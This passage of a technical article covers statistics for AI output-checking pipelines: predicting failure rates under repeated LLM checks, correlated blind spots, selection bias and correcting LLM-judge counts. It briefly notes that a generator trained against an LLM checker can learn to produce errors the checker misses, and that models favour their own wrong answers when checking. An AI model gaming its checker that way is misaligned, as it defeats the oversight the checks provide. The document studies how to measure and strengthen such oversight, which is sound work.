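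If each candidate has six recorded verdicts and a label, the tester can calculate the failure rate at every threshold from one to six using one set of candidates. With several prompts, the tester has to replay each prompt separately, because a pipeline that regenerates draws more candidates for harder prompts. The pattern across thresholds helps identify the cause of an error. The table applies the password task's measured averages to two cases. In the first, all leaks have the same approval rate. In the second, as in an earlier example, checkers never approve half of the leaks and approve the rest 36.8% of the time.

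| Approvals needed out of six | All leaks alike | Half never approved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.6% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 0.35% | 1.9% |

The average-rate estimator gives the first column in both cases, so if leaks differ, its predictions are too high at the most lenient threshold and too low at the stricter ones. A wrong base rate instead shifts all four predictions in the same direction.

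A tester can separate variance from bias by varying the calibration size. For example, they can split 500 calibration responses into ten samples of 50, predict the failure rate from each, and compare these predictions with the one from all 500. Errors that shrink with more data come from variance, while those that remain come from the estimator's assumptions or from a difference between the calibration and test data. Kazdan and colleagues used a similar design for repeated attempts at a problem, comparing predictions from few samples with results from 10,000 withheld samples per problem.

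Iyengar's data give better evidence about averaging than the two 1,000-output tests. On GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, a majority vote of nine checks raised the success rate by 4.8 points over a single check when the generator produced 64 candidates per question. The predicted gain was 10.0 points using pooled approval rates and 4.6 points using each calibration candidate's own approval rate.

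### Scoring the predictions

With results from several settings, the tester needs a way to score each estimator. Errors in percentage points give most weight to settings with high failure rates. The log error, the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the predicted and observed rates, treats a prediction of 2% for a true 4% the same as one of 0.2% for a true 0.4%. The choice of score matters for the Watts and Sokol tests:

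| | Average-rate | Per-response |
|---|---|---|
| Maths error, percentage points | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Password error, percentage points | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Average absolute log error | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| Underestimates | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The average-rate estimator has clearly smaller errors in percentage points, but the two estimators are practically tied on log error, each typically off by a factor of 1.2. Log error is undefined when a test finds no failures, so a tester should choose settings where failures are likely, or score each estimator by the probability it gave to the observed count.

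The direction of the errors matters too, because an underestimate can lead someone to deploy an unsafe pipeline. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of underestimates alongside the log error and notes that an unbiased method should underestimate half the time. The average-rate estimator underestimated both failure rates, as theory suggests it would at this threshold, but an unbiased method would also underestimate both a quarter of the time.

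Interval coverage is the share of results that fall inside their prediction intervals. Measuring it takes many tests. If 19 of 20 independent results fall inside, the Wilson interval for the true coverage is 76% to 99%. Results are not independent if they come from the same candidates at different thresholds, or if their predictions come from the same calibration sample. Such results give less information about coverage than the same number of independent results.

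A tester can also use prediction error to choose between estimators before the final test. Iyengar fits two models of the checker on half of each task's pilot samples and keeps the one that better predicts success at the full pilot size. A standard criterion based on how well each model fits the data it was fitted to led to the wrong choice on all three datasets where Iyengar tried it.

### How many outputs separate two predictions

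NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the usual formula for the number of outputs needed to tell a rate p₁ from a rate p₀:

N = [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The value 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of rejecting p₀ if the true rate is p₁. For p₀ = 2.2% and p₁ = 4.2%, the numerator inside the brackets is 0.456 and the difference is 0.02, so N is about 520 released outputs. Swapping the two rates, so that 4.2% is the hypothesis to reject, raises N to about 670. NIST also gives a correction for failures coming in whole numbers, which adds 50 outputs in either case. Distinguishing the maths predictions, 15.5% and 17.2%, would take about 3,650 outputs because they are much closer relative to the sampling error.

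These figures assume independent outputs. With the design effect of 7.6 from the earlier example of clustered prompts, 520 outputs become about 4,000.

The password test, with 1,000 outputs, had about 96% power to reject 2.2% if the true rate was 4.2%. It did not show which prediction was right, because the power calculation assumes that one of them is exactly right and the observed rate fell between the two. A tester who labels all candidates can instead compare the predicted shares of leaks released, 8.0% and 15.5%. This takes about 125 leaks, or about 570 labelled candidates at a base rate of 22%. That is roughly as much labelling as the test of 520 released outputs, but an error in the base rate no longer affects the comparison.

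### Why the chosen setting looks too good

A designer normally picks the setting with the lowest observed failure rate, and that rate tends to underestimate the setting's true failure rate. Suppose ten settings all have a true failure rate of 3%, and the designer tests each on 500 separate outputs. The standard error of each observed rate is 0.76 percentage points, and the lowest of the ten will be just under 2% on average. The bias comes from selecting the lowest rate, since each setting's observed rate is an unbiased estimate before selection.

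*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this optimism when candidates differ in true quality. The best of K measured candidates looks better than it is by

(1 − r)σκ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured values, r is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal values (1.54 for ten). In the example, r is zero and the optimism is 1.2 points. If the true rates varied as much as the measurement error, r would be one half and the optimism would be 0.8 points.

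A pass mark adds to the problem. A setting whose true failure rate is one standard error above the pass mark still passes about 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured rate is on average 1.5 standard errors too low.

The component method changes the form of this bias. Its predictions all come from the same calibration sample, so they share much of their error, and shared error has little effect on their ranking. In one of Iyengar's experiments, the largest error in predicted success averaged 11.1 points across settings, yet the chosen setting came within 0.54 points of the best. But someone who wants the cheapest setting that meets a limit on the failure rate will often choose one predicted to fall just below it. Even if the prediction is as likely to be too high as too low, the pipeline's actual failure rate will then exceed the limit nearly half the time.

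Wrong assumptions make the problem worse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which a model fits its historical data almost perfectly but is badly wrong about the option it selects, even with unlimited data and separate samples for choosing and evaluating. The average-rate estimator has a similar weakness because, when bad responses differ, its error grows with each unanimous check. A search for the lowest predicted rate therefore favours the settings where the estimator is least accurate. Splitting the calibration sample and applying the same estimator to the second half would repeat the error, so the designer has to run the chosen setting and count its failures.

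*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the accuracy developers report when they tune a model's instructions and score the best version on the same data used to select it. Across two subjects and two tuning methods, the reported accuracy exceeded the paper's reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points. Part of this gap is the best configuration's real advantage rather than optimism from reusing the data, because the reference averages over the shortlisted configurations and gives one that scores ten points higher only about 10% more weight. The paper's controlled simulations do show that the optimism grows with the number of configurations searched.

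### Held-out tests and Learn then Test

The simplest remedy is to test only the chosen setting, on fresh prompts. The ordinary binomial intervals then apply because the designer did not use the test data to choose the setting. If the setting fails and the designer tries another on the same data, the selection bias returns.

A designer who wants several approved settings to choose from can use the method in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). For each setting, it tests the hypothesis that the failure rate is above the limit. The p-value is the chance of seeing at most the observed number of failures if the rate were exactly at the limit, and for released outputs it comes directly from the binomial distribution. A correction for multiple tests then keeps the chance of approving any unsafe setting below a chosen level, such as 5%. The designer can pick any approved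 setting, including the cheapest, without further correction.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of settings. Up to ten checks give 55 combinations of n and t, so each setting needs a p-value below 0.09%. To support a failure rate below 1%, a setting then needs 697 released outputs without a failure, compared with 299 for a single setting fixed in advance. The 32 failures in 1,000 in the password task have a p-value of 0.37% against a failure rate limit of 5%. This is low enough if the setting was one of up to 13 candidates, but not if it was one of 55.

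Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing the 5% level among the settings. The designer orders the settings before seeing the test data, usually from strictest to most lenient, tests each at the full 5% level until one fails, and approves all the settings before it. But a poor first choice can end the procedure immediately. Very strict settings are a risky start if they release too few outputs to give a small p-value.

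*Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) uses one part of the data to choose which settings to test and in what order. It keeps only settings that no other setting beats on both cost and risk, ranks them by how likely they are to pass, and runs the fixed-sequence test on the other part. This method suits the choice of n and t because either estimator can supply the list of settings and their order. The p-values come from counted failures and, like the binomial intervals, need independent outputs or an adjustment for clustering. If the estimator is inaccurate, the designer may miss a cheap, safe setting, but the chance of approving an unsafe one is still at most 5%.

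## Predicting what additional checks will achieve when they share blind spots

Adding a check lowers the failure rate only if the new check rejects bad responses that the earlier checks approved. Repeated checks by the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and a prediction that ignores this can be wrong by a factor of 20 after five checks. Most of the calculations below are for pipelines in which every check must approve, because the theory is most complete for that rule.

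### The independence prediction

If every check must approve and the verdicts are independent, each check multiplies the odds of a bad release by β/α, the average approval rate of bad responses divided by that of good ones. *Odds Law* uses this relation to calculate how many checks a pipeline needs. To get from a base rate b to a target failure rate F, the number is

n = [ln(b/(1 − b)) − ln(F/(1 − F))] / ln(α/β)

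rounded up. In Aksu's example, 45% of candidates are bad, and each check approves 80% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones. Every check then divides the odds of a bad release by four, and five checks bring the failure rate down to 0.08%. Each further tenfold reduction takes only about 1.7 more checks.

Regeneration adds to the compute this plan needs. When all five checks must pass, the pipeline releases only a third of the good candidates, so it generates about 5.5 candidates for each output it releases.

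The formula is exact if its assumption holds, but Aksu acknowledges that the theory of partly correlated checks "remains open". Han proposes a simple version of that theory.

### When each bad response has its own approval rate

Han's model makes the same assumption as the per-response estimator. Each bad response has its own approval rate A, and checks of that response are independent of one another. The chance that all n checks approve it is therefore Aⁿ. The share of all bad responses that pass is the average of Aⁿ over bad responses, which statisticians call the n-th moment of A and write as mₙ. If the checks approve every good response, the failure rate is

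F = b·mₙ / (b·mₙ + 1 − b)

The first moment, m₁, is the average approval rate of bad responses. The independence prediction replaces mₙ with m₁ⁿ, which is correct only if all bad responses have the same approval rate. Otherwise the prediction is too low for every n above one, as in the earlier example of obvious and convincing errors.

The second moment, m₂, is the chance that two checks both approve a randomly chosen bad response. It determines the check correlation:

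ρ = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁))

A correlation of zero means that all bad responses have the same approval rate. A correlation of one means that checks always approve some bad responses and never approve the others, so a second check catches no additional bad responses.

To calculate the higher moments, Han assumes that approval rates follow a Beta distribution. With parameters c and d, its mean is c/(c + d), its check correlation is 1/(c + d + 1), and its n-th moment is a product of n fractions:

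mₙ = c/(c + d) × (c + 1)/(c + d + 1) × … × (c + n − 1)/(c + d + n − 1)

Each fraction is the approval rate that the next check gives to the bad responses that have survived so far. In Han's main example, the base rate is 50%, checks approve 30% of bad responses on average, and the correlation is 0.3. This gives c = 0.7 and d = 1.63. For five checks,

m₅ = 0.300 × 0.510 × 0.623 × 0.694 × 0.742 = 4.9%

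and the failure rate is 0.049/1.049, or 4.7%. The independence prediction uses 0.3⁵, or 0.243%, and gives a failure rate of 0.24%.

| Check | Approval rate of surviving bad responses | Failure rate if independent | Failure rate at correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2nd | 51% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3rd | 62% | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5th | 74% | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10th | 86% | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

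The two predictions agree for one check, so a tester who measures only one round of checking cannot tell which is right.

### Slow decay and the blind-spot ceiling

With a Beta distribution, the failure rate eventually falls in proportion to n^(−d), whereas with independent checks it falls exponentially. In the example, doubling the number of checks from 10 to 20 reduces the failure rate from 1.8% to 0.63%, and each later doubling divides it by about three. Reaching 0.1% takes about 64 checks, compared with the six given by the independence formula.

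The decay is slow because a Beta distribution always includes some bad responses with approval rates close to 100%. The exponential scaling described earlier requires a good response that checkers approve more often than every bad one, which is impossible under this distribution.

Some bad responses may be complete blind spots, which every check approves. If they make up a share e of all bad responses, mₙ can never fall below e, and the failure rate can never fall below

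be / (be + 1 − b)

With a base rate of 50%, the failure rate cannot fall below 9.1% if 10% of bad responses fall in blind spots, or below 1.0% if 1% do. Han describes the same limit as a ceiling on reliability. Additional checks can reduce the odds of a bad release by at most a factor of 1/e, where e is the share of bad responses that fall in blind spots.

### When more checks raise the failure rate

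Checks also reject good responses, and the approval rates of good responses vary too. The odds of a bad release after n unanimous checks are then

b/(1 − b) × (n-th moment for bad responses)/(n-th moment for good responses)

An additional check reduces these odds only if it approves the surviving good responses more often than the surviving bad ones. Han gives an example in which additional checks stop doing this. The approval rates of bad responses have the same distribution as before, and those of good responses follow a Beta(8, 4) distribution, with a mean of 67%.

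| Checks | Failure rate if independent | Failure rate in Han's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 22.4% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 21.3% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 24.9% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 37.7% |

The fifth check approves 75.0% of the surviving good responses and 74.2% of the surviving bad ones, so it still helps slightly. The sixth approves 76.5% and 77.7%, so it increases the share of released responses that are bad. In this example, the share of responses that nearly every check would approve is small among good responses and larger among bad ones. With enough checks, those bad responses make up most of what the pipeline releases.

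Han considers this case relevant mainly to pipelines that cannot regenerate, but the failure rates in the table also apply to pipelines that regenerate, for the reason given in the first section. Regeneration only hides the problem, because every user still gets an output. In the example, the pipeline generates about 9 candidates per released output with five checks and about 119 with twenty.

Regeneration does change the result if the checks have blind spots only on particular prompts. It raised the failure rate in the earlier example of easy and hard prompts, but it can also lower it. Suppose half of the candidates for each prompt are bad, and the checks catch every bad candidate on half of the prompts and none on the rest. If the pipeline stops after a rejection, a third of its released outputs are bad. If it regenerates until a candidate passes, the failure rate falls to 25%, because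 the prompts without blind spots now produce as many outputs as the others.

### Evidence that real checks share errors

Checks can share errors in two ways. A checker may be more likely to approve the kinds of errors its generator makes, which raises the average approval rate m₁. Repeated checks may also tend to approve the same bad responses, which raises ρ. Most published evidence concerns the first.

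In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models that answer questions about medical images. They collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models on five datasets and had every model judge each one without being told which model had produced it, for a total of 122,364 judgments. Their statistical model accounted for differences in how lenient the checkers were and how convincing the generators' errors were.

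All six models were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high. If a checker would accept a wrong answer from another model 60% of the time, these ratios imply that it would accept the same answer 78% to 93% of the time if it had written the answer itself.

Some of this effect may be a model's general preference for its own answers, right or wrong. In a second test with 1,200 answers, half of them correct, the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers than for right ones (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). The result varied widely between models. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the main test, did not prefer its wrong answers more strongly than its right ones. Whatever the cause, these results support Han's advice to measure approval rates on the generator's own errors.

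A checker's approval rate also depends on how capable the generator is. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models in every combination of generator and checker on 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems. Stronger generators made errors that were harder to catch. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Part of that gap could come from Qwen checking another Qwen model, but the trend held for nearly all checkers. Weaker generators made more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves.

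In that example, the checker's approval rate for bad answers rises from 32% to 83%. If the checker approves good answers equally often in both cases, switching to the stronger generator lowers the failure rate only if it cuts the odds that a candidate is bad by a factor of more than 2.6. A team that upgrades its generator therefore has to measure the checker again.

Zhou and colleagues also found that checkers recognised correct answers less often on hard problems. In 39% of the false rejections on the hard set, the checker made a mistake in its own attempt at a solution. The approval rate for correct answers therefore varies with difficulty, which is one of the conditions for additional checks to do harm.

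Tsui (2025, *Self-Correction Bench*) studied whether models correct errors in their own text. Tsui planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own partial answer and compared how often the model still reached the right result. Across 14 models without special reasoning training, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own answer. With that reduction, a model that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message would recover from about 28% of those in its own text.

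The 64.5% is a relative drop measured on planted errors, not the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking, as Han cites it. Tsui warns against reading it as an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use. Models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had actually made and left uncorrected when the same text came from the user. In reasoning models, the gap between correcting user-supplied errors and correcting their own was small or even negative. The checker in most pipelines already receives the candidate as outside text, so Tsui's result is mainly a reason not to rely on a generator to correct itself midway through an answer.

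None of these three studies measured the correlation between repeated checks of the same response, but other results give some idea of it. When Jin and colleagues hid a wrong answer from the model that had produced it and asked the question again, the new answer repeated or was compatible with the original error 79% of the time and was right only 8% of the time.

*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) tested models by asking them the same yes-or-no questions several times. One task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, resembles a checker's job. At a low sampling temperature, the setting that controls randomness, two calls to Qwen2.5-7B disagreed on only about 0.6% of examples. If the model's accuracy was between 80% and 95%, the correlation between the two calls being correct was at least 0.93, so a repeat added almost nothing.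 Raising the temperature makes repeats more useful but each call less accurate. For Llama 3.1-8B on a different task, voting over five calls gave almost no accuracy gain at temperature 0.2 and a gain of 2.6 percentage points at 2.0, where single-call accuracy was lower.

Watts and Sokol's password data imply a lower correlation. The per-response estimator predicted that about 15.5% of leaks would get at least three approvals out of six. A Beta distribution with the measured average approval rate of 18.4% gives the same figure when the correlation between checks is about 0.2. When three checks must all approve a response, that correlation would raise the predicted failure rate from 0.20% to about 0.9%. These estimates come from 11 leaks on a single prompt, so they are only a rough guide.

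### Estimating the correlation from a few repeats

Two verdicts on each bad response are enough to estimate ρ. Suppose a tester collects 200 bad responses from the pipeline's own generator and checks each one twice. Both checks approve 31 responses, exactly one check approves 58, and neither approves 111. The estimates are

m₁ = (2 × 31 + 58)/400 = 0.30

m₂ = 31/200 = 0.155

ρ = (0.155 − 0.09)/0.21 = 0.31

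This is the moment estimator. Its standard error is about 0.07 if the responses are independent, which gives a 95% interval of 0.17 to 0.45. The failure rate with five unanimous checks is then between 2.2% and 8.3%, assuming a Beta distribution, a base rate of 50%, checks that approve every good response, and a known average of 30%. This range is wide, but all of it is far above the 0.24% predicted under independence. Finding 200 bad responses takes about 900 labelled candidates at a base rate of 22%.

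With R verdicts per response, the subset averages described earlier estimate the first R moments. For predictions beyond R checks, Han suggests two models of how approval rates vary:

- A beta-binomial model assumes a Beta distribution and finds the two parameters that make the observed approval counts most probable. It gives a prediction for any number of checks, but it cannot represent a group of responses that every check approves.
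- A nonparametric mixture makes no assumption about the shape. It finds whichever collection of approval rates and weights makes the counts most probable, and this can include a group at exactly 100%. It needs more verdicts per response to give a reliable answer about such a group.

Han tested these methods on simulated data with 4,000 responses per experiment. With ten verdicts per response, the moment estimator gave correlations of 0.050, 0.291 and 0.502 when the true values were 0.05, 0.30 and 0.50. With two verdicts per response, it gave 0.274 when the true value was 0.30. In another experiment, Han fitted the beta-binomial model to eight verdicts per response and predicted the failure rate for up to 25 checks. The predicted rate for five checks was 4.6%, and the true rate was 4.7%.

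These results show that the estimators work when the model is correct, but not that real checkers follow the model, because all the verdicts were synthetic and the true failure rate at five checks was calculated from a Beta distribution. Predicting the five-check rate is also an easy test, since the model was fitted to eight verdicts per response. Han explains how to apply the method to real logs but reports no results from any.

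### Why five repeats cannot reveal a blind spot

Another of Han's simulations compares two sets of bad responses. Checks always approve 10% of the responses in the first set, but approve that same 10% only 97% of the time in the second. With a base rate of 50% and good responses that always pass, the failure rate levels off at 9.1% in the first case as more checks are added, and eventually falls to zero in the second.

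A response with a 97% approval rate passes all five checks 86% of the time (0.97⁵), so the two cases differ only slightly in how many responses get five approvals. A small change in the approval rates of the other 90% of responses could explain that difference. With 50 checks, a response with a 97% approval rate passes all 50 only 22% of the time, so most of the group gets at least one rejection. Using 50 checks, Han's nonparametric mixture estimated that checks always approve 10.0% of responses in the first case and 0.0% in the second.

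With R checks per response, a tester cannot reliably distinguish a bad response that the checker always approves from one whose approval rate is within about 1/R of 100%. To find out whether 100 checks would be better than 20, the tester therefore needs many verdicts per response, but can concentrate them on the bad responses that passed every early check. This group is usually small and includes all the responses that reveal a blind spot.

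### Bounds that do not assume a shape

Liu's method uses two verdicts per response without assuming a Beta distribution. It finds the best and worst results among all distributions with the measured m₁ and m₂. Liu developed it to predict how often a majority of repeated answers is correct, but the same mathematics applies to approvals of bad responses.

Suppose a pipeline releases a candidate if at least two of three checks approve. A bad response with approval rate A passes with probability 3A² − 2A³, so the share of bad responses that pass is 3m₂ − 2m₃. Two verdicts per response do not reveal the third moment, but they do limit it:

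m₂²/m₁ ≤ m₃ ≤ m₂ − (m₁ − m₂)²/(1 − m₁)

With an average of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.3, m₂ is 0.153 and m₃ lies between 0.078 and 0.122. Between 21.5% and 30.3% of bad responses therefore pass the two-of-three rule. Assuming independence gives 21.6%, which is at most 0.1 percentage points too high but could be up to 8.7 points too low. If all three checks must approve, the share that passes is m₃, between 7.8% and 12.2%, which rules out the independence prediction of 2.7%.

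One extreme comes from a set of bad responses in which checks never approve 41% and approve the rest 51% of the time. The other comes from a set in which checks always approve 11% and approve the rest 21% of the time. Fewer bad responses pass the two-of-three rule in the second set. More pass under unanimity, because no rule can remove the blind spot that lets the 11% through.

The same two sets also give the lowest and highest failure rates for larger numbers of unanimous checks. With a base rate of 50%, five checks give a failure rate of 2.0% for the first set and 10.3% for the second. Even if the tester knows m₁ and m₂ exactly, Han's 4.7% is only one possibility in this fivefold range. Collecting more verdicts per response lets the tester measure more moments, which narrows the range.

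In practice, m₁ and m₂ are estimates, so Liu calculates a joint confidence region for them and takes the widest bounds over that region, which makes the method cautious. In two tests on new data, the lower bounds on the accuracy improvement from three votes were 0.70 and 0.72 percentage points, and the observed improvements were 3.2 and 4.7 points.

### Different models and different evidence

If repeated checks are strongly correlated, the designer can replace some of them with a different kind of check. The new check can help even if it is worse on average. In Han's main example, a second check by the same model approves 51% of the bad responses that passed the first. A weaker checker that approves 40% of all bad responses would also approve 40% of those that passed the first check, provided its errors were unrelated to the first checker's.

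The most common suggestion is to use a checker from another family, or series of related models. Lu and colleagues compared 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks. Checking improved accuracy most when the checker came from a different family than the generator and least when a model checked itself. The benefit also shrank as the two models' answers became more similar. Shared errors may not be the only thing that limits the benefit of checking. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models already check their work while answering, which leaves fewer errors for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs but in only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's.

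There is also evidence that changing model families is not enough, because some errors seem to get past almost any model. Han cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models from seven families, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes. By the effective sample size formula, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.3 independent votes. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was hardly more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B for checking strong generators, because both missed most of the errors.

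These results are compatible because they concern different relationships. A checker from another family may be less lenient towards the generator's errors and still approve the same errors as the other checkers. Running both checkers on the same bad responses and counting how often both approve will show how much they overlap. If each approves 30% and both approve 10%, their errors are close to independent, since independence would give 9%. If both approve 15%, using the checker from the second family is hardly better than running the first checker again.

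Checks can also differ in the evidence they use. According to *Odds Law*, no series of checks that all rely on the same evidence can be more accurate than the best possible decision from that evidence. A check that runs code, looks up a source or recalculates a result can exceed that limit because it adds new evidence.

Jin and colleagues tried to get a similar benefit from a single model with a method called MirageCheck. The model first identifies a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival. It then looks for that detail without seeing either answer, and finally decides which answer the observation supports. On average, MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 72.9% for an ordinary check. When the model instead solved the problem again without seeing the proposed answer, it accepted about 90%.

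The published averages imply that MirageCheck also approved fewer right answers, about 62% compared with 84% for the ordinary check. An approval from MirageCheck therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by about 0.64, while an approval from the ordinary check multiplies them by 0.87. MirageCheck is better than the ordinary check but still weak, and on two of the datasets it used an average of nine model calls per answer.

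Formal tools such as proof checkers and type systems can be much stronger. *Odds Law* gives them as examples of checks that stay reliable even if the generator searches for errors they will miss, because their rules limit what they can wrongly accept. A language model checker has no such guarantee, and a generator trained to pass it can learn to produce the errors it misses. However, a proof checker only establishes that a proof matches a formal statement. If the statement mistranslates the user's question, the proof checker will approve the wrong answer however many times it is run.

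## Correcting the estimate when a model labels the failures

Labelling released outputs by hand is slow, so testers often use another language model, called a judge. Unlike a checker, a judge only labels outputs for measurement and does not affect what users receive. It can label 10,000 outputs cheaply, but it makes mistakes, and a larger sample does not remove them. The methods below correct the judge's failure count using a smaller set of human labels, which they treat as correct.

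### What a judge's count measures

Suppose a pipeline has a true failure rate of 1%, and the judge flags 80% of failures and 5% of good outputs. Among 10,000 released outputs, it flags 80 of the 100 failures and 495 of the 9,900 good outputs. The total is 575 flagged outputs, which gives an apparent failure rate of 5.75%.

The 95% Wilson interval around this count is 5.3% to 6.2%. It is valid for the share of outputs that the judge flags, but it is far from the failure rate. As the number of outputs grows, the interval converges to 5.75%.

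Let TPR (true-positive rate) be the share of failures that the judge flags and FPR (false-positive rate) the share of good outputs that it flags. With F as the failure rate, the flag rate is

Q = F × TPR + (1 − F) × FPR

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true failure rate. This judge overstates failure rates below 20% and understates higher ones. Improvements are also hard to see in its count, since halving the failure rate to 0.5% would lower the flag rate only to 5.4%. A more lenient judge could understate even a low rate. In *SLMJury* (2026), accepting wrong answers accounted for about 60% to 65% of the three best small judges' errors.

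### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the tester knows both of the judge's error rates, solving the equation for F gives the failure rate:

F = (Q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and Lee and colleagues apply it to judges. In the example, it gives 0.0075/0.75, or 1%.

The numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small error in the FPR has a large effect on the corrected failure rate. Suppose the tester estimates the FPR from 200 good outputs with human labels. The judge flags 10 of them on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. The corrected rate is 2.3% if it flags 8 and −0.3% if it flags 12.

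Let J be the number of outputs that only the judge labels, H₁ the number of human-labelled failures and H₀ the number of human-labelled good outputs. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[Q(1 − Q)/J + F² × TPR(1 − TPR)/H₁ + (1 − F)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/H₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

Adding judge labels shrinks only the first term. When failures are rare, F² is tiny and the FPR term dominates. With 10,000 judge labels and 1,000 human labels on randomly chosen outputs, the standard error is 0.98 percentage points. Counting the failures among the 1,000 human labels alone gives a standard error of 0.31 points, so using the judge roughly triples the standard error.

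Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for this correction to beat counting. If the judge is equally accurate on failures and good outputs and its labels cost nothing, it must be right more than 85% of the time when half of the outputs are failures, and more than 99% of the time when 1% are. None of the seven judges they assessed on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between model answers, was accurate enough at any failure rate. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

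Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs on each of two benchmarks. The correction needed fewer human labels than counting did for six pairs on one benchmark and for none on the other. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether it would help. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as counting. These comparisons also overstate the judge's benefit, because they leave out the work of finding enough failures to measure the TPR. At a failure rate of 1%, a random sample of 200 outputs has a 13% chance of containing no failures.

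### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average without dividing by TPR − FPR. It works as follows:

1. The judge labels a large sample of released outputs. In the example, it flags 575 of 10,000, or 5.75%.
2. People label a separate random sample from the same pipeline, and the judge labels it too. Suppose that people find 10 failures in 1,000 outputs and the judge flags 58.
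3. The tester calculates how far the judge overcounts on this sample, which is (58 − 10)/1,000, or 4.8%.
4. The tester subtracts the overcount from the large-sample flag rate, which gives 0.95%.

The same calculation can start from the human count. The human-labelled sample has a failure rate of 1.0% and a flag rate of 5.8%, compared with a flag rate of 5.75% in the large sample. The human-labelled sample therefore seems to contain slightly too many suspicious outputs, so the method lowers the estimate by this difference, 0.05 percentage points.

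The estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as both samples are random draws from the same population. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, the estimate has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the judge is perfect. In the example, its standard error is 0.74 points, still more than twice that of counting, because the adjustment adds random variation from the judge's false alarms, which are about five times as common as failures.

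A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ:

F = (human failure rate) + λ × (flag rate in the large sample − flag rate in the human-labelled sample)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.12. With H human labels, the variance is then

F(1 − F)/H × [1 − ρ²J/(J + H)]

where ρ² is now the squared correlation between human and judge labels. It is 0.10 in the example, so even unlimited judge labels would reduce the variance by only 10%.

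| Method, with 1,000 human labels and 10,000 judge labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.98 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.74 points |
| Counting the human-labelled failures | 0.31 points |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.30 points |

To make the judge more useful, the tester should first reduce its false alarms. Cutting the FPR from 5% to 0.5% would raise ρ² from 0.10 to 0.49, while catching every failure would raise it only to 0.16.

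Chen and colleagues compared the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with human labels for a random 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for one model's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with PPI++. However, an ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 human labels alone would have been about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges were weak, and estimating the weight from so few labels adds error.

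### Constrained maximum likelihood

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within limits. Their method uses a small dataset with both human and judge labels and a much larger one with judge labels only. In the small dataset, let h₁₁ be the number of failures that the judge flags and h₁₀ the number it misses, and let h₀₁ and h₀₀ be the numbers of good outputs that it flags and passes. In the large dataset, the judge flags j₁ outputs and passes j₀. The log-likelihood is

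h₁₁ ln(F × TPR) + h₁₀ ln(F(1 − TPR)) + h₀₁ ln((1 − F)FPR) + h₀₀ ln((1 − F)(1 − FPR)) + j₁ ln Q + j₀ ln(1 − Q)

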